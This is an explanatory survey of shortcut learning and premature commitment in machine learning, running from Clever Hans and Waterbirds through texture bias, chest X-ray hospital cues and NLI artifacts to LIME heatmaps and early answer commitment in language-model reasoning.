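# Shortcut Learning and Premature Commitment to One Answer in Machine Learning Models

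## What shortcuts and premature commitment are

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine learning models to reach right answers by relying on unintended cues. If an image classifier's training photographs mostly show cows in pastures, it may learn to respond to the grass and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Such a model scores well on data that resemble its training data, so the fault can stay hidden until someone uses the model in a different setting. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped such failures in image recognition, language processing and game-playing under one name. Other researchers use the terms "spurious correlations", "confounders" or "Clever Hans" behaviour for much the same thing, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) documents.

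Premature commitment is settling on one rule or one answer before the available evidence or reasoning has ruled out the alternatives. It can happen during training, when many rules fit the data and the training procedure keeps one of them. It can also happen in use, when a language model's answer stops changing soon after its written reasoning begins.

### Decision rules and shifted tests

A classifier implements a decision rule: it takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. Nobody writes the rule by hand. Developers collect examples with the correct labels attached and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to make its average error on those examples as small as possible. This is ordinary training, known in the technical literature as empirical risk minimisation. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

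(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output and the loss ℓ grows as the output gets further from the label. The formula refers to the answers and to nothing else. A rule that gets the labels right for a silly reason scores as well as one that gets them right for a good reason.

Geirhos and colleagues showed the consequence with a toy example, in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that broke the link between position and category. It had learned to classify the objects by position, whereas a person would have used their shape.

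The possible rules for this task form four nested sets. The largest contains every rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which every picture does. The second contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning that they work on the training pictures but fail on new pictures of the same kind. A rule that only stores each training picture with its label would do this. To detect overfitting, developers hold back a random part of the data and test the model on it. The third set contains the rules that also pass this test. For stars and moons, these include rules based on shape, on location, and on the number of white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. The fourth set contains only the intended rule, which here is the one based on shape.

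A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but is not the intended rule. It works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change in ways that would not affect the intended rule. An ordinary test cannot expose it, because location, size and shape go together in the held-back pictures of stars and moons just as they do in the training pictures. Exposing it requires a shifted test (also called an out-of-distribution test), which uses data where the link between the cue and the label is broken or different. Such a test catches only rules that depend on what it changes. Moving the stars and moons around would expose the location rule but not the pixel-counting rule, and randomising their sizes would do the reverse.

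Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location, so the network's choice was consistent with the data. A reason to prefer shape has to come from outside the data, possibly from the model's design. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, which treats each position in the image separately. A convolutional network looks for the same patterns everywhere in the image, so it could not have taken this shortcut.

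### The Waterbirds data and worst-group accuracy

Researchers usually describe shortcuts in photographs using two kinds of feature. A core feature, such as the shape of a bird, is a property of the input that the intended rule uses. A spurious feature, such as the scenery behind the bird, goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, about 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background.

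Label and background together define four groups. Sagawa and colleagues give the total of 4,795 training images and the size of the smallest group, and Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list all four. (Some papers attach the same four numbers to the wrong groups, so it is worth checking which is which.)

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a rule that reads only the background |
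|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water labels 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95.0%. It mislabels every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. On the test images, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, the same rule scores exactly 50%.

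The average therefore depends heavily on how common each group is. Sagawa and colleagues weight their test averages by the group sizes in the training data, where waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the total. A model could misclassify every one of them and lose little more than a percentage point of average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. The background-only rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) express the same measure as the highest error rate in any group in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*.

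Real networks fall between that rule and the intended one. In the 2019 experiments, a standard image network that had gone through the training set only once scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to what it would score by using the background alone. After full ordinary training, the average was only 3.5 points higher, at 97.3%, but the worst-group score was 53.3 points higher, at 60.0%.

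The fully trained network also labelled every training image correctly, including the 240 that a rule based on background gets wrong. This may be because large models rely on the spurious feature for most examples and memorise the exceptions, an explanation the 2020 paper supports with simulations. Memorising the 56 training images of waterbirds in forests does not help the model classify new ones.

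A network can learn to recognise birds and still have a low worst-group score. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on data with the usual 95% match between bird and background and measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. They also trained a network on a version with no exceptions, where background and bird predict the label equally well. Its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% with backgrounds present, but it also reached 94% on grey. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the scenery, when present, often had more influence on their predictions.

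Worst-group accuracy is limited because somebody must define the groups first. A model that scores well across the four Waterbirds groups may still depend on another cue that nobody has labeled.

### What makes a feature spurious

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance would be spurious. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates, though a model can base a shortcut on either. For example, waterbirds do spend more time near water, but if only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, that correlation would exist only in the dataset.

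*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that appears with more than one label, so the training data must contain exceptions to the correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts* disagrees, arguing that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. This objection seems right, because location in the stars-and-moons pictures predicted the category without exception and was still a shortcut.

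Statisticians define a spurious correlation more strictly, as one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on causal definitions. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed to carry over to new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it would do social harm. A correlation can be spurious by one of these definitions and not by another. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well and continue to do so. The definition in Geirhos and colleagues depends on whether a rule fails under changed conditions and on people's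 judgement about which rule was intended, which the training data cannot supply.

### Premature commitment in training

Bell and Wang note that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly. Training returns one of them. Whether it has settled too early depends on what evidence the data provided about the others. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) draw a useful distinction on this point in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

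Sometimes the spurious feature carries information that the core features lack. Doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, and a doctor may know things about the patient that the photograph does not show. A classifier that uses the ink can then outscore one that uses only the skin, at least on photographs from the same source. It has learned a shortcut, because the ink will be missing when the classifier has to make the diagnosis itself. But training did not settle on the ink prematurely, because the data did support using it.

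In other cases, several rules fit the training data and pass the ordinary test equally well, which is called underspecification. A procedure that compares rules only by those scores cannot distinguish between them, but it still returns one. D'Amour and colleagues found that the outcome can depend on details as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting parameters. The rules are not always equally likely to be chosen, since trained networks tend to use simple features before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Keeping one rule while others fit equally well is premature commitment in training. The stars-and-moons network and the network trained on Waterbirds without exceptions are clear examples.

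The two faults can therefore occur together or separately. The ink-reading classifier uses a shortcut but involves no premature choice. A procedure that picks the intended rule by luck from among tied rules has committed prematurely, even though it hasn't produced a shortcut.

### Premature commitment in use

After training, a language model's parameters normally stay fixed, and it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and this often improves results. The model's preferred answer may stop changing many lines before the reasoning ends, although readers tend to assume that the answer comes from the reasoning.

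Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, make this precise for yes-or-no questions. At each point in the text they compute

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers if it had to continue with one of them there. A positive δ favours "yes". Commitment is the first point at which δ favours the answer that the model eventually writes, by a margin of at least 2 (about 88% against 12%), with no later reversal before the answer appears. An observer can locate this point only afterwards, since a reversal might always come in the next line.

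*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar condition about reversals, and does not count an early correct answer if a wrong one follows it. On that measure, its models committed mostly near the end of their reasoning, even though they could sometimes give the right answer at the start.

Researchers also commonly use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some piece of information from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object, the core feature, in the bottom half. Some of these networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the group of images they did worst on, yet a probe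 could still identify the harder object from their activations. Similarly, finding a language model's answer early with a probe does not show that the model has settled on it.

Early commitment does not reduce accuracy when the answer is right. On an easy question, the model may have no other answers left to rule out. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used a probe to decide when to stop a model's reasoning early. This reduced token use by up to 80% on a broad multiple-choice test, with similar accuracy, and by up to 30% on a harder set of science questions.

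Researchers differ on when early commitment counts as premature. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call it premature only when it prevents useful revision, and stress that a model can commit just as firmly to a wrong answer as to a right one. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) uses a rule that is easier to apply, counting commitment as premature if a wrong option takes the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and never loses it. About a third of the errors it examined in one image-and-text model met that condition. This does not show that early commitment makes errors more likely, because the figure excludes questions the model answered correctly, where it may have committed just as early.

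Premature commitment can happen in training or in use. In both cases, the model settles on one candidate before anything has ruled out the others, but the processes are quite different. Training changes the parameters, and the resulting rule affects every later input, while a commitment in use concerns a single question. A shortcut could connect the two if a cue in the question's wording immediately brings up an answer and the reasoning then follows it. A model might also settle early because the question is easy, or because its own first sentences constrain what comes after. Establishing whether the two kinds of commitment have a common cause requires more evidence than their resemblance.

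## Early demonstrations in images, X-rays and text, 1907–2019

Some researchers call shortcut learning "Clever Hans", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. Its owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited it around Germany in the early 1900s. When asked to add two numbers or work out a date, Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. The German board of education set up a commission that included a veterinarian, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo to investigate. In September 1904 the commission concluded that the performance involved no tricks.

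The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation and published it in 1907. He kept spectators away from the horse, brought in questioners other than von Osten, and had some of them ask questions whose answers they did not know. He also used blinders to control whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans could still answer strangers correctly, which ruled out fraud by von Osten, but only if the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right (89%) when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 (6%) when he could not.

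Pfungst then watched the questioners. Without knowing it, they grew tense in posture and face as the taps approached the right number, then relaxed at the last tap. Their relaxing was Hans's cue to stop.

Stopping when the person relaxes gives the same answers as arithmetic, provided that the person knows the answer and the horse can see them. More demonstrations under those conditions could not have separated the two rules. Pfungst changed the conditions, which worked as a shifted test. However, he never managed to make Hans stop at a wrong number by giving the signal early. Doing so would have shown more directly that the signal controlled the tapping. Researchers who study neural networks can run that kind of experiment more easily because they can edit the input however they like.

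### The tank legend

The best-known machine-learning counterpart to Clever Hans is a story that is probably untrue. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did very well on photographs held back from training, then failed on a new batch. Someone noticed that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

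The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions contradict each other on almost every detail. In the 1992 version, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the photos with tanks were taken on sunny days. In others, the cue is the time of day, the trees, or a difference in film development. In some versions the network detects any tank, and in others it has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones.

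The story may have grown out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a talk in Los Angeles. In a 2013 email, he recalled that about half a century earlier the speaker had described a network that could detect tanks, and that he had suggested it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The essay conjectures that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a 1964 paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Their method removed much of the information about overall brightness, so it may not have been able to take this shortcut. The Army then classified the final reports, which left Kanal and Randall unable to publish the results.

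In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether an explanation method would help people notice the fault. People often retell the story as if the network had learned this by accident.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that the underlying problem, though real, is not especially common or serious. If it were, people could cite many useless deployed systems instead of a fictional story from the 1960s. This is a fair challenge, and the research below only partly answers it, because most of the examples are experimental models that nobody had deployed. Some of these models did learn shortcuts by accident, however, including an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark.

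### Datasets and backgrounds

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve datasets then used in computer vision research a photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time, against about 8% for guessing. The datasets differed in more than the objects they showed. When Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only pictures of cars from five datasets, the classifier was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, for example, and another had many racing cars.

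These habits matter because a model trained on one collection learns what cars look like in that collection. In one comparison cited in the tank essay, a car classifier trained on ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs, scored 57% on ImageNet's own cars and 36% on cars from another dataset, PASCAL. Despite this large drop, the classifier had clearly learned something about cars in general, and no pair of datasets produced a score near zero.

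The well-known example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, by Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona (2018). They ran a few photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. "Cow" was among the top tags for a cow in an alpine pasture, with 99% confidence, but for a cow on a beach the top tags included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". A few pictures are weak evidence, and Beery and colleagues used them only to introduce the problem.

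Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, which photograph wildlife automatically. Each camera stays in one place, so all of its pictures share a background. They trained a network on images from some locations, then tested it on new images from the same locations and from other ones. It misclassified about 19% of the animals at familiar locations and 41% at unfamiliar ones.

They also trained and tested the network on images cropped closely around the animal. The error rates fell to about 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, so errors were still more than twice as common at new locations. Cropping leaves some background around the animal, and new locations also differ in lighting, viewing angle and distance. The test therefore shows that part of what the network learned did not transfer, but not whether the scenery or something else was responsible. Identifying the cue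 requires changing one thing at a time, as Pfungst did.

### Shape against texture

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture nearly always indicate the same category. A cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a network can classify it by either. In 2018, two groups challenged many researchers' assumption that image networks learned shapes by combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

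Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested a trained network on silhouettes of objects filled with the surface texture of other objects. Shape seemed to play some role for silhouettes of artefacts, but little or none for those of animals. Networks failed completely on outline drawings and glass figurines, but recognised some plain silhouettes.

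The most informative experiment in that study showed that the networks used local shape, the contours of an object's smaller parts, while people relied on global shape, the overall arrangement of its outline. When Baker and colleagues disrupted the global shape and kept the local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local contours and kept the global shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed.

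Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, drew a simpler contrast, which became much better known. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) They used a technique called style transfer to make cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One of them has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks had to assign each image to one of 16 categories, and the researchers counted how often the answer matched the texture and how often it matched the shape:

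texture bias = T / (T + S)

Here T is the number of answers that matched the texture, and S is the number that matched the shape. The formula excludes answers that matched neither.

People chose the shape almost every time. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, a 2023 review, reports that the texture bias of networks trained on ImageNet ranged from 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on the architecture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues concluded that these networks rely more on textures than on global shapes. They also pointed to evidence that a model restricted to small image patches could still do well on ImageNet, so recognising textures might be enough to solve the task.

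Changing the training images reversed the bias toward texture without a change in architecture. The same researchers repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A standard network trained on these images chose the shape in about 81% of its shape-or-texture decisions, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary photographs.

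#### The 2025 reassessment

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test was stacked towards its result. They have three complaints about the design:

- The "texture" contained more than texture. It carried over colour and pieces of outline from the second object, so a network that chose the texture category may have been responding to those.
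- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from the whole image therefore received far more evidence for the texture category.
- People gave their answers by clicking on icons that showed the silhouette of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also object that a conflict image shows only which cue determines the network's answer when two disagree, and one cue might prevail merely because it is more prominent. Suppose a network can recognise a cat equally well from its outline or its fur. In a conflict test it may choose fur every time and appear unable to use outlines. Removing the fur would show that it can still recognise the cat from its outline.

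Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and 12 networks using 800 photographs in 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from written category names, which avoided the problem with the icons.

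The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images. ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional network, and ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent one. CLIP learns from images paired with captions.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
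| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 did fairly well with less texture but lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the image was cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. More elaborate training of the same architecture greatly reduced this reliance, and CLIP came closest to the human results.

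Their test also has a weakness, since it does not suppress the features equally. By their measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network might well lose more accuracy from the shuffle for that reason alone. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the tiles meet, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

Comparing people with networks on the same transformation avoids much of this difficulty. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so this network depended on texture more than people did, even if texture was not its main cue. Dependence on texture also varies with the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained networks of the same design on aerial and satellite images, removing texture substantially reduced performance. Texture may be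 the best way to recognise a field from above, which would make it a core feature for that task.

#### Outlines on their own

Neither design shows whether a network can recognise an object from its global shape alone. In the suppression test, people kept 96.5% of their accuracy with the global shape disrupted, even though they can recognise objects from outlines. To test for this ability, researchers have to show the network only the outline.

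In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, a group led by Biyu He at New York University compared how people and more than 200 networks of many designs recognized objects. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the researchers used altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some were solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur with no visible contour. Another set filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept the internal details but destroyed the overall outline. The networks consistently did worse than people when they had only the silhouette to go on, and no network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions.

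The comparison does not establish that the problem is structural and will persist with larger models or more data, although Voss (2026) presents the finding as evidence of this in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*. Two hundred networks could have the same weakness because their training data and objectives are similar, and Voss also reports that the paper's leading explanation concerns how networks are trained. The large difference between the two versions of ResNet-50 in Burgert's table is another reason for caution, but that test used shuffled tiles, and better training may not help as much with silhouettes.

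*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) suggests that "texture bias" may be the wrong name for the weakness. The study used computer models of objects to produce 120,000 images with substituted textures. When only the external contour conveyed an object's shape, five leading networks classified images correctly by shape 35% of the time and by texture 27% of the time. By the formula above, that is a texture bias of 44%, so the networks followed shape slightly more often than texture. They were still much worse at recognising shape than people, who were right 87% of the time when instructed to classify by shape.

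The two tests differed because the networks received no such instruction. But *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* points out that this difference cannot explain the gap, because 87% is also well above the 61% the networks reached when either answer counted as correct.

The results are easier to reconcile when we consider what each test measures. Conflict images measure which cue prevails, suppression measures which cues a network can do without, and silhouettes measure whether one cue is enough. The networks that Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested favoured texture in conflict images, but this did not prove that they relied mostly on texture in ordinary photographs. The evidence that networks make poor use of an object's overall outline is stronger, because it comes from both Baker's altered contours and the 2026 tests with silhouettes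 and substituted textures.

### Hospitals in chest X-rays

Shortcuts are more serious in medicine, where a model that does well at one hospital may be used at others. John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

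A model trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai data together can therefore do well by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

A rule that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUC of about 0.86. From the figures above, about 92% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images come from the NIH. If a random pneumonia image is paired with a random image from the other group, the rule ranks them correctly when the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. This happens with probability 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74. In another 25% of pairs, both images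 come from the same hospital and get the same score, so their order is a guess that is right half the time, which adds about 0.12. Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 when they sorted the images by hospital in this way.

The network they trained on the pooled data had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. They also showed that a network could identify the hospital with more than 99.9% accuracy. The images contained many clues, such as the small metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right, which look different at different hospitals. Portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to move, also leave visible signs in the image.

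The pneumonia model could have used the hospital as a cue, since the information was available, but its lower score in Indiana could also have come from differences in patients or equipment. To test this, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at the two hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. The tenfold difference raised the score on new images from those hospitals but brought no similar improvement in Indiana, as one would expect if the model used the hospital's identity.

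Zech and colleagues found that models performed significantly worse at an outside hospital than at their own hospitals in three of five comparisons. In the pooled data, the hospital was real evidence of illness, like the doctors' ink marks, so training did not settle on it prematurely. But a rule based on the hospital could not help decide which of two patients in the same hospital was ill.

### Answering from half the text

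Researchers found similar faults in language models at about the same time, many of them in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The task seems to require comparing the two sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing.

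Suchin Gururangan, Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses. It labelled 67% of the examples correctly in SNLI, a large dataset where always giving the most common answer would have scored about 34%. It scored about 53% on MultiNLI, a more varied dataset. Adam Poliak, Jason Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same approach on ten datasets. It did better than always giving the most common answer on most of them, and scored about 69% on SNLI.

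The hypotheses in SNLI contain clues to their labels because of how people wrote them. Paid crowdworkers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers with many captions to get through developed habits. To write a false sentence quickly, they could use a negative word such as "nobody", or say that someone in the middle of an activity was sleeping. For a true sentence, they could replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral sentences often added a detail that the caption did not mention, such as a person's height or a reason for what they were doing.

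A partial-input test of this kind can reveal a flaw in the data without showing that a model that reads both sentences uses it. To test for that, Gururangan and colleagues separated the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Three models that read both sentences scored around 85% on the full SNLI test but only around 70% on these harder examples. The drop suggests that the models relied on the traces, although some of these examples may also have been harder for other reasons.

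#### Word overlap and the HANS test

Models that do compare the premise and hypothesis can still do it badly. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen (2019) suspected that many models answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. To test this, they built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. In half of them, this rule or a stricter version of it gives the wrong answer.

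In one pair, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor." All five words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, so the overlap rule gives "entailment". But the correct answer is "not entailment", because the actor paying the doctor doesn't imply that the doctor paid the actor.

Swapping the two nouns in the hypothesis gives "The actor paid the doctor." This sentence contains the same five words, so the overlap rule gives the same answer, which is now right. A model that only checks for shared words cannot get both cases right, because that requires working out who paid whom.

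Models could do well in training without working out the grammar. McCoy and colleagues counted the examples in the MultiNLI training set where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The overlap rule gave the right answer for 2,158 of them (89%) and the wrong answer for 261. Those 261 were less than 0.1% of the roughly 393,000 training examples, so a model could ignore them with almost no effect on its training accuracy, just as a network trained on Waterbirds can ignore the few waterbirds in forests. The rule is also much simpler than working out the grammar, which may be another reason training favours it.

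McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. One was BERT, which Google had released in 2018 and which was then among the best language models available. BERT was right about 84% of the time on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, all four models did very well when the overlap rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, they were right less than 10% of the time in most categories of sentence, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT did better than the others in some categories but was still far below chance overall. Scores that low indicate that the models were consistently following a wrong rule rather than guessing.

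The sentences in HANS come from templates, and some are so odd that similar ones would rarely appear in practice. The test was designed to distinguish between two rules, and its scores do not estimate how often a model would make mistakes on everyday text. The much larger language models that followed BERT handle sentences like these far better, though they have shortcuts of their own.

#### Arguments and the word "not"

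Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao (2019) began *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* with a result that seemed too good to be true. In the task, a model is given a claim, a reason for it, and two possible assumptions linking them, and has to choose the assumption that makes the argument work. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

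BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the background knowledge the task required, and they looked for cues in the wording of the assumptions. The strongest single cue was the word "not". It appeared in exactly one of the two assumptions in 64% of the examples, and that assumption was correct in 61% of those examples.

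A model that used only this cue, choosing the assumption that contains "not" and guessing when the word does not help, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50, or about 57%. But there were other cues to combine with it. When Niven and Kao gave BERT just the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, its best run reached 71%. BERT could therefore gain most of its advantage over guessing without seeing the argument.

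They then balanced the data by adding a second version of each example with the claim negated. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the argument needs the other assumption, that all the other search engines redirect to Google. The two assumptions keep the same wording, but the correct answer changes. Each word in them therefore appears equally often in right and wrong answers, so no cue in the assumptions can help.

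Niven and Kao trained BERT again on the balanced data. Its average score was 50%, the same as guessing, and its best run scored 53%. The original training set had only 1,210 examples, so BERT might have learned more about arguments from a larger one, but its earlier score of 77% had come almost entirely from the wording.

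## Methods for finding shortcuts, 2016–2026

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models relied on word overlap before they built HANS, and Niven and Kao examined the wording of their examples because BERT's score seemed too high. People who check a new model often have no such suspicion. They need to work out which cues the model might be using and then confirm that it uses them. Many of the methods below do only one of the two.

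### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an input according to how much they contributed to the model's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method of making them called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any classifier. For a photograph, it has four steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
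2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the category of interest.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability by adding up a weight for each visible patch.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's output for the copy z, g(z) is the simple formula's prediction, and π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. The patches with the largest weights form the explanation.

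For text, LIME highlights words instead of image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-back posts. The explanation highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier scored only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of the unrelated words did worse on the held-back posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

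In the wolf-and-husky experiment mentioned earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifier on 20 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and none behind the huskies. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two predictions were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky in snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing heatmaps for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

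The same students answered both times, so part of the change may have come from a second look. Many had also thought of snow without help, which makes the study a weak test of whether heatmaps reveal a cue that nobody suspects.

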